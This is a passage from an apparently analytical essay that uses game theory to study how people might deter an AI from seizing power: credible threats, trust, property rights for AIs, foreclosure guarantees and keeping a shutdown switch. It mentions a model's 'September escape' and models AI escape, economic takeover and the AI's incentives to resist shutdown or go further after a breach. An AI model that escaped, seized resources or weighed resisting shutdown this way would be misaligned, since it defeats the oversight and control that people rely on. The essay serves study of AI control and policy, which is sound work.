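At *h* = 90%, the required credibility is 71%. If *h* is 25% or less, no threat is enough. Earning the AI's trust could therefore do as much for deterrence as building a better doomsday machine. More trust can also make up for a less credible threat. A 90% credible threat works if the AI is more than 48% sure that people will keep their word, while a 70% credible threat requires it to be about 93% sure.

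After the September escape, OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved and would start again with a new one. This was a sensible precaution, but a model with lasting goals of its own, if it expected the same fate for a small breach as for a large one, would have nothing more to lose by going further. Milder penalties for smaller breaches would leave it something to protect, much as a limited blow does in Powell's argument.

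Salib and Goldstein want to make peace more valuable to both sides. In their basic model, people and an AI get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property and make contracts that courts enforce. An AI could then sell its work, keep what it earned and expect further trade, which a war would end. People would also profit from the trade, so they would have a selfish reason to respect those rights.

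If the prospect of further trade raised the payoff from peace to 6,000 each, neither side would want to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still be better off fighting, because it would get 1,000 instead of the 0 it would get by doing nothing. Rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because each side still has to trust the other.

People could also repeal the rights they had granted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between states: how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It identifies two obstacles. A country that becomes much stronger may no longer care about penalties that seem large today, and its leaders or their aims may change. Between people and an AI, the first obstacle mainly affects the AI's promises, because the AI is the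 side growing stronger. The second affects people's promises, since a parliament might grant AIs property rights one year and confiscate their property the next, after an accident and an election.

Public vows would not help much. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain by it. Voters might have even less sympathy for an AI. Courts could be more dependable if human businesses also relied on the contracts, because refusing to enforce them would hurt those businesses too.

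Patell and Guest also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that make it difficult or impossible to break a promise later. For an AI, people might place its earnings with trustees in several countries, so that no single government could seize them. People could not safely give up the power to switch the AI off. Doing so would prevent them from treating it unjustly, but they would also lose their easiest means of punishing it. As a compromise, they could keep the switch, publish the grounds for using it, and restore any model that an independent inquiry cleared.

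Such assurances need not be perfect. Patell and Guest point out that a state only needs to reassure its rivals enough to keep them from starting a war, and only until circumstances change. People could likewise settle for moderate trust while they worked on better ways to control AI.

An AI with property rights could legally buy the port and the grid operator, and so take over the economy in small steps. Limits on what an AI may own would make this harder, but they would also make trade less attractive to it. If they lowered the value of trade from 40 to 30, the threat to wreck the economy would need to be 78% credible to deter seizure, even if the AI trusted people completely.
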